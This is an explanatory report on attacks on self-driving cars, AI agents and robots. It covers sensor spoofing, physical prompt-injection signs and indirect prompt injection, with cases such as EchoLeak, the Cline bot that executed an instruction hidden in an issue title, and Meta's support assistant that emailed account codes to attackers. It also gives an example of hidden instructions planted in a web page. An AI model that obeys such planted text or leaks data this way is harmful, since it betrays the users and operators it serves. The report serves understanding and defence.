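Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, misled two driver-assistance systems with ordinary pictures. When they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. It also braked for an image of a pedestrian that they projected onto the road. The other system, a Mobileye 630, issued false notifications.

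They argue that a patch cannot simply remove the weakness, because nobody trained the networks to tell a real object from a picture of one. Their remedy adds four small networks that examine an object's light, surface, context and depth. In their own tests, the combination had a detection rate of 99.4% with no false alarms.

### Tests on ordinary cars

For years, researchers tested sticker attacks almost entirely on academic neural networks. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four ordinary cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and tested whether three published attacks could hide signs from them. They do not name the four cars, under an agreement with the manufacturers, but they list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

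An attacker usually cannot examine a car's software, so the team designed the stickers on two publicly available networks and tested whether they also worked on the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which made five functions to attack. With three attacks and two networks, there were 30 combinations, and the team tried each one three times.

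The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One of the two successes used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had carried over between academic networks less than 20% of the time. A production car can therefore be more vulnerable than a laboratory network, but an attacker would not know in advance which car, and every attack on the vulnerable car's speed-limit function failed.

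Wang and colleagues ran the tests at 5 miles per hour, in sunshine, on the roof of a car park. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because the estimate counts every sale by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands.

The researchers also found that three of the four cars, after recognising a sign, stored the result until they had passed the sign's location. In the test, the researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. The three cars still treated the sign as present.

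A car has several chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, which makes hiding a real sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose it has *n* chances, and the attack works at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work every time, which has probability *p*ⁿ. To fake a sign, it has to work only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five chances and *p* = ½, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. The chances are not actually independent, because successive camera images look alike, so the gap may be smaller. When Wang and colleagues counted success this way, some attacks with published rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker knew the network.

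Memory alone probably does not explain why attacks failed on the four cars, though. The one car that stored nothing resisted every attack, and the car fooled by the two successful attacks did store signs. On the cars, the team tested only hiding signs, so their conclusion that faking them is easier comes from the mathematics and research networks. The billboard experiment fits that conclusion, since a fraction of a second was enough.

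If a robotaxi's map shows a stop sign at a junction, the car should still be able to stop there when stickers on the sign prevent its cameras from detecting it. A fake sign at roadworks is harder to rule out, because the car has to obey real temporary signs that are not on any map.

### Lidar spoofing at 60 km/h

An attacker can use a laser to add points to a lidar's point cloud, which creates a ghost object, or to drown out the echoes from a real object so that it disappears. Earlier demonstrations worked from at most 15 metres away, mostly on a lidar that was standing still. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented a roadside device in 2025 that keeps its lasers aimed at a moving lidar from up to 110 metres away. They ran three main driving experiments on private roads:

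| Aim | Who or what drove | Top speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a pedestrian | A person | 60 km/h | At least 96% success until the car was 20 metres away |
| Hide an obstacle | Autoware, an open-source self-driving program | 5 km/h | The vehicle hit an inflatable car; without the attack it stopped 7 metres short |
| Create a ghost wall | Autoware | 15 km/h | The vehicle stopped and did not move on during the attack |

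A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, so it would have no margin left if the pedestrian appeared in the data only at that distance. But the high-speed test measured only what the lidar and its detection software registered, and the pedestrian stood beside the lane for safety. The crash happened at walking pace. Sato and colleagues think the attack would very likely also work on a fast self-driving vehicle, but they had nowhere to test this.

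Newer lidars are harder to attack. Many vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats ghost objects that depend on predicting the scan. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, checking that a returning pulse has the pattern they sent out. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another. A more elaborate fingerprint would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

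The team's second attack, designed for lidars with fingerprinting, hid the pedestrian in every case beyond 50 metres but in only about half of cases at 20 to 30 metres. At that shorter distance, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so the result there is weak evidence of how well the attack works.

This kind of attack also requires expensive equipment, and the current version works only on straight, flat roads. Drowning out the echoes leaves an unusual random pattern in the point cloud, which software could detect and respond to by slowing the car. The researchers warned makers of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles before publishing, and acknowledge that robotaxis may have their own defences.

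Other work suggests that attackers can do more than fool obstacle detection with lasers. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used lidar spoofing to give a moving robot a false position, and *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) studied electromagnetic interference with a lidar sensor's electronics.

### Combining several sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture of the surroundings. How much it helps depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. If the car brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker has to deceive all of them to hide a pedestrian, but only one to make the car stop. If the software requires two sensors to agree, it is harder to create a false obstacle but easier to hide a real pedestrian. Actual systems weigh the evidence in more complicated ways, but they still have to trade false alarms against missed obstacles.

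The Tesla in the billboard experiments seems to have followed the cautious rule. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, because the car reacted to pictures that its radar and ultrasonic sensors did not detect.

Sato and colleagues consider sensor fusion far from sufficient as a defence, because Level 4 vehicles depend heavily on lidar and other researchers have also deceived cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. The warning is reasonable, but their crash test does not prove it, because obstacle detection in that test relied on lidar data. To defeat a car that makes full use of its cameras, an attacker would have to hide the same pedestrian from lidar and cameras at the same time, which is much harder than deceiving each sensor separately in a laboratory.

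Companies disagree about how far to separate the parts of the driving software. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo considers such networks insufficient by themselves and has a separate validation layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer should catch a dangerous plan caused by a planning error, but if an attacker has removed a pedestrian from the data it receives, a path through the pedestrian looks clear.

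Cautious sensor fusion and stored signs both make it harder for an attacker to hide real objects but easier to plant false ones. If robotaxis work this way, a roadside attacker is more likely to make a car stop than to make it hit someone. An unnecessary stop can still cause a crash on a fast road.

### Signs that give orders

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and answers in text. Engineers want to use these models in cars and robots to handle rare scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand around a collision. A model that can read a roadworks sign can also read an attacker's sign. It may act on the attacker's words, a physical form of prompt injection, because it does not reliably separate the data it examines from the instructions it should follow.

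Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, studied an attacker who can place a sign in view of a machine but has no access to the machine or its network. The attacker knows the written task that the developers gave the machine's model and can test signs on the same model beforehand. The team used a language model to suggest short phrases, then had a program search for the phrase and colours that worked best across several pictures. One sign reading "Proceed" had no effect, but the same word in slightly different colours worked.

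They tested two general-purpose models without adapting them: GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, and InternVL2.5 8B, a small model that anyone can download. The models had four tasks:

- DriveLM, a research driving agent, answers questions about pictures from six cameras and then selects an action. It worked on recorded street scenes.
- A drone in an emergency has to pick the safer of two roofs in a simulation.
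- CloudTrack, a tracking program for drones, has to find a particular police car in simulated aerial pictures.
- A small real vehicle has to stop because another one is in its way.

On the pictures used to design the signs, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 81.8% of cases for DriveLM and 72.8% for the drone landing. For aerial tracking, the introduction to *CHAI* gives a figure of up to 95.5%, while the detailed results show 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL. The fairer test is on new pictures, next to how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer without any sign:

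| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than InternVL without a sign but was easier to mislead with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If they are right, a more capable model is not automatically safer. The signs appeared to affect InternVL less partly because it often gave the wrong answer without them. It failed a third of the driving scenes with no attacker present, so it is not ready to control a car.

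When there was a sign on the obstacle, GPT-4o's written explanations described the other vehicle and mentioned a possible collision, but still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked on DriveLM, so bystanders might not understand what a sign is for. In a simulation of the whole landing manoeuvre, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the dangerous one in 92% of runs once the team put a sign there.

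*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by someone who does not know what the user has asked the model to do and cannot try out signs on the deployed system. The attack still succeeded in 70% to 98% of simulated cases across ten models, so the weakness is not limited to GPT-4o. On a camera-equipped ground vehicle, it succeeded more than 80% of the time.

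These were all research systems, not robotaxis in service. Waymo does use a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, but only to give the driving software "hints" about unusual scenes. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control, and Ling and colleagues report that speed currently keeps them out of safety-critical control in cars. In Waymo's example, the model recognises a burning vehicle and prompts the car to take another route. A malicious sign that misled a model used this way would be more likely to cause a needless detour than a collision. Waymo has also trained its model on driving data, so the percentages for GPT-4o do not apply to it, although Burbano and colleagues point out that such training does not by itself remove the weakness.

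No simple defence works on a public road. A filter could delete all text from the camera pictures, but then the model could not read a road worker's sign. A household robot could accept instructions only from people it can identify, but a car has to respond to police officers and road workers it has never encountered. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a machine has to check whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and its task. Part of that check need not involve language. A separate program that blocks any movement towards a detected obstacle would have stopped the small vehicle regardless of the sign.

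### Jamming by ordinary use

People can also obstruct robotaxis without deceiving a sensor or a model. Fortune (2023) reported that Safe Street Rebel, a protest group in San Francisco, encouraged people to place traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis. Each cone immobilises one car until someone removes it. The group objected that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles.

The fifty simultaneous orders to a San Francisco dead end had a wider effect. Riley Walz, a software engineer known for pranks, organised them at dusk one day in July 2025. He revealed the stunt that October in a post calling it the first "WAYMO DDOS" (Bedigan, 2025). A DDoS, or distributed denial of service, is an attack that floods a service with requests until genuine users cannot get through.

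Nobody got into the cars. According to Carscoops, each car left after about ten minutes, and the $5 no-show fees cost the group about $250 in total. People nearby who wanted a ride could not get one, and Waymo suspended all rides within two blocks overnight. Hong notes that California already required companies to show that they can safely monitor and update their fleets. Those rules were of little help here because the group ordered the cars through the normal app.

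Walz thought Waymo had handled the situation well and compared it to the end of a big concert. Waymo said its system automatically limits the number of cars it sends to one area. The limit kept the jam from growing, but suspending rides also cut off everyone else in those two blocks, which is what a denial-of-service attack is meant to achieve. A company would struggle to avoid this because it can't easily tell fifty pranksters from fifty concertgoers until the cars leave empty. Higher no-show fees would deter some pranksters but also penalise customers who are merely late.

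The method would be hard to use against a whole fleet. Waymo had more than 2,000 cars at the time, so the stunt tied up at most 2.5% of them. Each false order occupies one car for about ten minutes, plus the drive to the pickup point. To keep 2,000 cars busy, an attacker would need to place thousands of orders an hour, spread over several cities to stay under the local limits, and Waymo could block the accounts after their first few no-shows.

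## How can AI agents and robots be taken over?

The printed signs in *CHAI* misled drones and a small vehicle because a model that can read text in its surroundings may also act on it. AI agents have the same weakness. They read emails, web pages and files, many written by strangers, and anyone whose text reaches an agent can try to take over the agent without a password. Robots that run on language models share this weakness, and some also have flaws in their radio links similar to those in the Jeep.

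### Why a model confuses data with orders

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the assistant's software joins several texts into one long sequence: the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page itself. The model then calculates

P(next token | all tokens so far)

for every possible next token. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The formula has no separate places for orders and data. Developers can put markers around the web page and train the model to ignore orders between them, but the markers are tokens too, and the training produces a tendency, not a rule.

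The author of a web page with a recipe for tomato soup could add a line, in white letters on a white background, asking any AI that summarises the page to end by praising turnips. The user cannot see the line, but the software passes all the page's text to the model. The model learned from many examples in which instructions were followed by text that complied with them, so praise of turnips may be a likely ending for the summary. The model may also ignore the line, or mention that the page contains an odd request. The outcome depends on the wording, the model's training and some chance.

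The soup page is an example of indirect prompt injection, called indirect because the attacker never interacts with the model directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a less innocent example. A job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the recruiter's model approves the applicant for interview.

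The title refers to an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases, and careless websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed straight into a query, so a visitor could type a command. Websites can prevent this completely by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, so David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never find a complete remedy for prompt injection.

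### When the model can act

The turnips do no harm because the assistant can only write a summary. An agent's model can also write tool calls, which are structured text that the surrounding software carries out, such as by sending an email or running a program. The model produces a tool call the same way it produces a summary, one token after another, so text that can corrupt the summary can also trigger an action. According to David C, developers should assume the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

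Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The attacker tricks it into using rights that the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they cannot make that check reliably.

Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for such attacks. The hidden text shows that attackers are attempting this, but not that any agent has made a payment.

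Established companies have also injected prompts into AI agents. As part of its measures against abuse, Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts to try to get local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company has said it will stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

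The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot searches for relevant material before it answers, so the researchers wrote a long email covering many office topics to make it likely to turn up. Once Copilot retrieved the email, its text became part of the model's input, alongside the company's internal documents. The email contained instructions to find the most sensitive information in that input and put it into a web address in the answer. When the employee's browser contacted that address, it sent the information outside the company.

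Microsoft had put several safeguards in the way, and each failed for a different reason:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A filter that looks for prompt injection in incoming text | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Removal of outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
| A list of sites from which the browser may load images | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
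| Naming the sources of an answer | The email asked the reader not to refer to it |

The browser loads images automatically, so the researchers disguised the address as an image, and no click was necessary.

The attack could have exposed anything in the model's input, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox and files. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3, in the critical range. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed it on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) mentions emergency patches, but the full fix came about four months after the discovery. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

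Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to actually steal data from a product in service, though only researchers extracted any data, to prove that they could. Simon Willison writes in a post, also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, that he had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products, but those required a click. He calls the combination that makes such attacks possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. An attacker cannot steal data this way if any one of the three is missing, but an email assistant is hard to build without the first two.

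Blocking one way of stealing data does not block the others. In June 2026, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* described another flaw in Copilot. This one required the user to click a link, but Copilot could again search for private data and put it into an outgoing request. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, and there were no reports of attacks.

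### Two attacks with real victims

In February 2026, an attacker used one AI agent to tamper with another, the coding assistant Cline, which programmers install from npm, a public library of software packages. Cline's developers used a bot based on the Claude model to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. The attacker put an instruction in the title of a report, and the bot carried it out, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the blog grith.ai. The attacker was then able to steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

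People downloaded the tampered version roughly 4,000 times in the eight or so hours it was available on 17 February. It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without users' permission. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that "no malicious code was delivered", while the grith.ai analysis points out that OpenClaw has full access to the computer. Both descriptions are accurate, but the same credentials would have let the attacker distribute something much worse. Cline withdrew the version, revoked the stolen credentials and published a clean release.

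A security researcher had tested the weakness on a copy of Cline's project. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the case, found that the attacker spotted this test and used it to exploit the weakness before the researcher announced anything. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the researcher denies testing on Cline's own project.

A much larger case involved Meta's AI support assistant, and it seems to have the most confirmed victims of any in the first half of 2026. Meta had announced the assistant in March as a way for Facebook and Instagram users to solve account problems. Attackers asked it to email them verification codes for other people's Instagram accounts, and it did. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The intruders could read direct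 messages, contact details and dates of birth, and take over linked accounts.

The news site 404 Media revealed the attacks after seeing messages in which hackers discussed the method, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*. The messages suggested that the method had worked for several months, but Meta's official notice dates the first attacks to about 17 April. Meta switched the assistant off, removed the code that let it reset accounts, told victims to change their passwords and began checking its other chatbots. According to Whittaker, the attack worked only on accounts without two-factor authentication, a second login step.

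Meta denies that the AI was at fault. It says the assistant "functioned as intended", but a bug in separate code meant the email address was not compared with the one on file. If so, this was not really prompt injection, since the attackers made a plain request and an ordinary check was missing. But the case still supports the NCSC's advice. A model that talks to strangers should not be able to reset a password unless conventional software, which no one can persuade, has verified the request.

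### Measuring resistance

Developers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that make the model do what the attacker wants. This rate depends heavily on the test. A fixed list of old attacks makes the model look safer than it is, because the developer may have trained it on similar ones. An adaptive test, in which the attacker revises the wording after each failure, is closer to what a determined criminal would do.

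The number of attempts matters just as much. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for its model Claude Opus 4.5 from a test by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time. With ten attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in about a third of cases, and with a hundred, in about 63%. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, those figures would be 40% and more than 99%. The lower results suggest that the model resisted nearly every attempt in some situations and gave way easily in others.

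Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker had a success rate of about 1% against the same model in a web browser with additional safeguards, and acknowledged that this still left a meaningful risk. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so these figures are more useful for understanding how attack success is measured than for judging today's assistants.

Figures from different laboratories are hard to compare because each chooses its own tasks, tools and attacks. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) addresses this by testing 14 models with adaptive attacks and isolating one variable at a time. Buyers need this kind of comparison more than another score from a vendor.

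Even a low success rate can mean many victims. If an attacker sends the same email to 100,000 people whose AI assistants each fail 1% of the time, about 1,000 attacks succeed, and the other 99,000 emails cost almost nothing to send.

### Containment or better training

The NCSC says developers can only contain the flaw. David C recommends designing the system so that a successful injection does little damage, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high. David C also takes a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. For example, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email should be able to do only what the stranger could do.

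Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a more elaborate design in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot call any tools. Conventional software carries out the plan and controls which data may go where. In the soup example, the hidden line could still spoil the summary, but it could not add a step such as sending an email.

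Others have more confidence in improving the model and its filters. Reddy and Gujral argue that strictly separating external text from internal text could have blocked EchoLeak, and they suggest tagging external content and instructing the model never to follow orders in it. Ravia's company sells filters that monitor an assistant while it works, and recommends them for all AI agents. David C accepts that tags and training make attacks harder, but warns against products marketed as able to "stop" prompt injection. EchoLeak supports this warning, since an email in ordinary office language got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.

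The two sides differ mainly in how much risk they would accept. Reddy and Gujral also want restricted permissions, and David C also recommends making injection harder. The disagreement matters most for agents that need all three parts of Willison's trifecta to be useful. An assistant that answers customers' emails by looking up their orders has to read strangers' text, consult private records and send a reply. The privilege rule is workable here, since the assistant would look up only what that customer is entitled to see. An AI assistant with access to an executive's whole mailbox is harder to restrict without making it useless.

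For that kind of agent, the NCSC's argument currently seems stronger. Better training lowers the number of successful attacks, but limits on the agent's permissions still work when the training fails. These limits make the agent less convenient to use, which vendors have a commercial reason to avoid.

### Robots that can infect one another

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw, which they called UniPwn, in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. It affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. An attacker within Bluetooth range could use it to gain complete control of the robot's computer.

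The weakness was in the function that connects a new robot to the owner's Wi-Fi. The set-up messages were encrypted, but all the robots used the same key, which Makris and Finisterre had obtained. Anyone with the key could pass as the owner. The software then ran part of the Wi-Fi details as a command instead of treating them as plain text.

That mistake is the same kind as SQL injection, so unlike prompt injection it can be fixed completely. Each robot needs its own key, and the software must never execute what a user types in. The researchers contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped replying in July. At the end of September, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would distribute them soon.

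An infected robot could search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over in the same way, without a person's help. The researchers described this as a possible consequence of the flaw and did not report an outbreak. Valasek and Miller had raised the same idea for cars, but an infection could have more time to spread between robots, because a warehouse or laboratory may keep many identical machines within a few metres of each other for days, whereas two cars of the same model usually pass in seconds.

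A team from the security group DARKNAVY showed a similar spread at GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, in 2025. They took over a Unitree humanoid by speaking to its built-in AI agent, then used it to infect a second robot that had no internet connection. A hijacked robot struck a dummy on stage. The attack combined the two kinds of weakness, using a language model to get in and a short-range radio link to spread. A stage demonstration gives little indication of how long the team had prepared or how often the attack fails, but this one shows that keeping a robot offline is not enough protection if other robots are nearby.

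Makers could also misuse their own access. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, reported in 2025 that the G1 sent data about its condition to servers in China every five minutes without informing its owner.

A robot that understands images can be manipulated with written instructions. Ling and colleagues, whose printed signs misled a camera-equipped vehicle, also ran a small experiment with four models and found that a model is more likely to follow a sign that addresses it by its assigned name. An attacker could learn this name if the robot is sold to the public. The researchers suggest that an attacker could print the text on an ordinary object such as a poster or a plastic bag.

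Eslami and Yu propose a defence for vehicles that would also suit robots. One AI agent interprets the user's wishes, and another proposes manoeuvres. A program without any AI then checks each proposal against fixed limits, such as the distance to obstacles and the maximum acceleration, before anything reaches the motors. This could keep a deceived robot from hitting a person its sensors have detected. It would not stop the robot from carrying a parcel out of the front door against the owner's wishes, because that movement is physically safe. The check should also run on a separate computer, or an intruder with the access that UniPwn gave could switch it off.

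### How agents and robots differ from cars

Type approval has gaps, but it requires carmakers to show that they manage cybersecurity and updates. Email assistants and household robots don't need this approval. General product law applies to them, but usually no authority examines a model's security before it goes on sale.

A low price also limits how much security buyers can expect. In July 2025, Unitree announced a humanoid for about $5,900, far less than a new car. A maker charging so little has less money per machine for security tests and years of updates, and a household is unlikely to hire someone to check the robot. But low prices help researchers, who can buy a robot and take it apart. Software assistants have the advantage that vendors can often fix them centrally, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

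Users of an AI agent, unlike robotaxi passengers, can often change what the software is allowed to do. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, had a flaw that let any other browser extension start one of nine built-in tasks by faking a mouse click. Through these tasks, an attacker could make the assistant read the user's emails, documents and calendar. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated its severity high by default and critical once the user had switched on a mode called "Act without asking", in which the assistant read the data silently.

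The same product can therefore be much riskier in one home than in another. Asking the user before each action is a safeguard, but people who have to approve dozens of harmless steps a day soon approve them without reading, or turn off the requests. A vendor can reduce this problem by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, and by keeping some permissions off whatever the user prefers.

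## What would happen on the roads if a whole fleet were hacked?

As far as anyone has reported, no hacker has taken over a whole fleet of self-driving cars. The evidence comes from hacks of single cars, from traffic models, and from accidents in which fleets stopped without an attacker. It supports some outcomes much better than others:

| Outcome | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An attacker misuses one car | Researchers have done it, for example with the Jeep's brakes at low speed |
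| An attacker takes data from many cars | Researchers reached location histories through Subaru's staff website, and thieves have taken data from carmakers' servers |
| Many cars stop at once | It has happened by accident in San Francisco and Wuhan, but not through a hack |
| Many cars drive dangerously at once | None; the idea rests on reasoning about updates and shared software |

Hackers would probably find it much easier to stop a whole fleet, or a single car, than to control it. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) lists several kinds of hack that security experts have considered, many of which end with the car stopped. For instance, protective software may detect tampering and stop the car.

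An attacker would need a way to make the cars drive dangerously, most plausibly a malicious update, and would also have to get past any separate braking system. The harm could be far greater than in a mass halt, since even a few dozen cars that ignored pedestrians might kill people before the operator noticed. But such an attack remains conjecture, whereas researchers can model a mass halt and compare the model with real events.

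### How stopped cars close a road

Vivek and colleagues, most of them physicists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, studied what happens when many connected cars stop at the same moment. Their model applies to cars with or without drivers. They simulated cars following one another and changing lanes on a three-lane road, then stopped a random selection of them. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the runs and continued at a much lower rate in the others. The runs ranged from no disabled cars to all of them, so the 85% figure is not a forecast.

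In these runs, the outcome depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometre and hardly at all on how busy the road was. The disabled cars formed a barrier across all the lanes as soon as they stopped, whereas an ordinary jam builds up gradually behind an obstacle.

The chance of such a barrier is

P = 1 − [1 − (*s*/*L*)ⁿ⁻¹ · (2 − *s*/*L*)ⁿ⁻¹]^((*L*·*d*)ⁿ)

where *n* is the number of lanes, *L* the length of the road, *d* the number of disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, and *s* a distance of 14 metres. The formula follows in four steps:

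1. Two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if their centres are less than *s* apart along the road, because a third car cannot weave between them. The 14 metres are twice the space that a car takes up in dense traffic.
2. If both cars are at random positions, the chance that they are at least *s* apart is (1 − *s*/*L*)². The chance that they are closer is therefore 1 − (1 − *s*/*L*)², which equals (*s*/*L*)(2 − *s*/*L*). On a one-kilometre road, that is 0.014 × 1.986, or about 0.028.
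3. A barrier across *n* lanes needs *n* − 1 such pairs in a row, so this chance is raised to the power *n* − 1.
4. Each lane contains *L*·*d* disabled cars, which gives (*L*·*d*)ⁿ ways to pick one car from every lane. The square bracket is the chance that one such pick leaves a gap. Raised to the number of picks, it is roughly the chance that they all do, and subtracting that from 1 gives P.

With six disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, a two-lane road has 36 possible pairs, and P = 1 − 0.972³⁶, or about 0.64. A three-lane road has 216 possible triples, but each has a chance of only 0.028², or about 0.0008, of forming a barrier, so P is about 0.15. Six cars per kilometre is less than 5% of the number in bumper-to-bumper traffic. For a one-kilometre road, the formula gives:

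| Disabled cars per km in each lane | Two lanes | Three lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | Less than 0.1% |
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

Doubling the number of disabled cars roughly quadruples the chance that they block every lane with two lanes, and multiplies it by nearly eight with three, as long as that chance is still small. A fleet failure can therefore do much more damage than the same number of breakdowns spread over a year.

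The formula closely matched the simulations. It also matched real traffic, which Vivek and colleagues checked by taking recorded car positions from a US government dataset and "disabling" some of the cars at random.

### From one road to Manhattan

The team then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. They calculated each street's chance of being blocked, closed streets at random according to those chances, and checked which parts of the city a driver could still reach.

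With fewer than about 10 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, only small areas were cut off, and drivers could reach a hospital from nearly everywhere. At about 13, the city broke up into small, disconnected areas. Above about 20, almost every road was blocked. A density of 13 means disabling roughly a tenth of all the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets.

Smaller numbers of disabled cars can still cause serious trouble in one place. With 2,500 disabled across Manhattan, more than 95% of the street network stayed open, but in one random run they blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. A single run is little evidence of how often this would happen.

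Known robotaxi fleets in individual cities are smaller than 2,500 cars. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco in December 2025, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) gives a similar figure for the Chinese company Baidu in Wuhan. Waymo had about 3,000 cars nationally, but they were spread over several cities.

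In a hypothetical city with 2,000 kilometres of traffic lanes, it would take 26,000 disabled cars to reach the threshold of 13 per kilometre of lane. Disabling a fleet of 1,000 would leave only half a car per kilometre of lane, and a two-lane kilometre of road would have less than a 1% chance of being blocked. If the model is roughly right, hacking a fleet of that size could not cut a large city into pieces.

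Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each account for around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimate that disabling one of these makes at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up Manhattan's road network, and that disabling two would have a more than 95% chance. They assume that the attacker can stop every car of the make while it is moving, including old ones without an internet connection. The researchers who got into Kia's and Subaru's systems could not do this. The estimate is best read as a warning about what could happen if carmakers built a remote stop function into all their cars.

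### What the model leaves out

Robotaxis gather where the customers are, so their positions are not random. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped simultaneously in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets. They were close together in the traffic lanes and blocked access to the neighbourhood's streets. Ten cars scattered across the city would have blocked very little. Clustering makes a fleet failure more likely to paralyse one neighbourhood and less likely to break up the whole road network.

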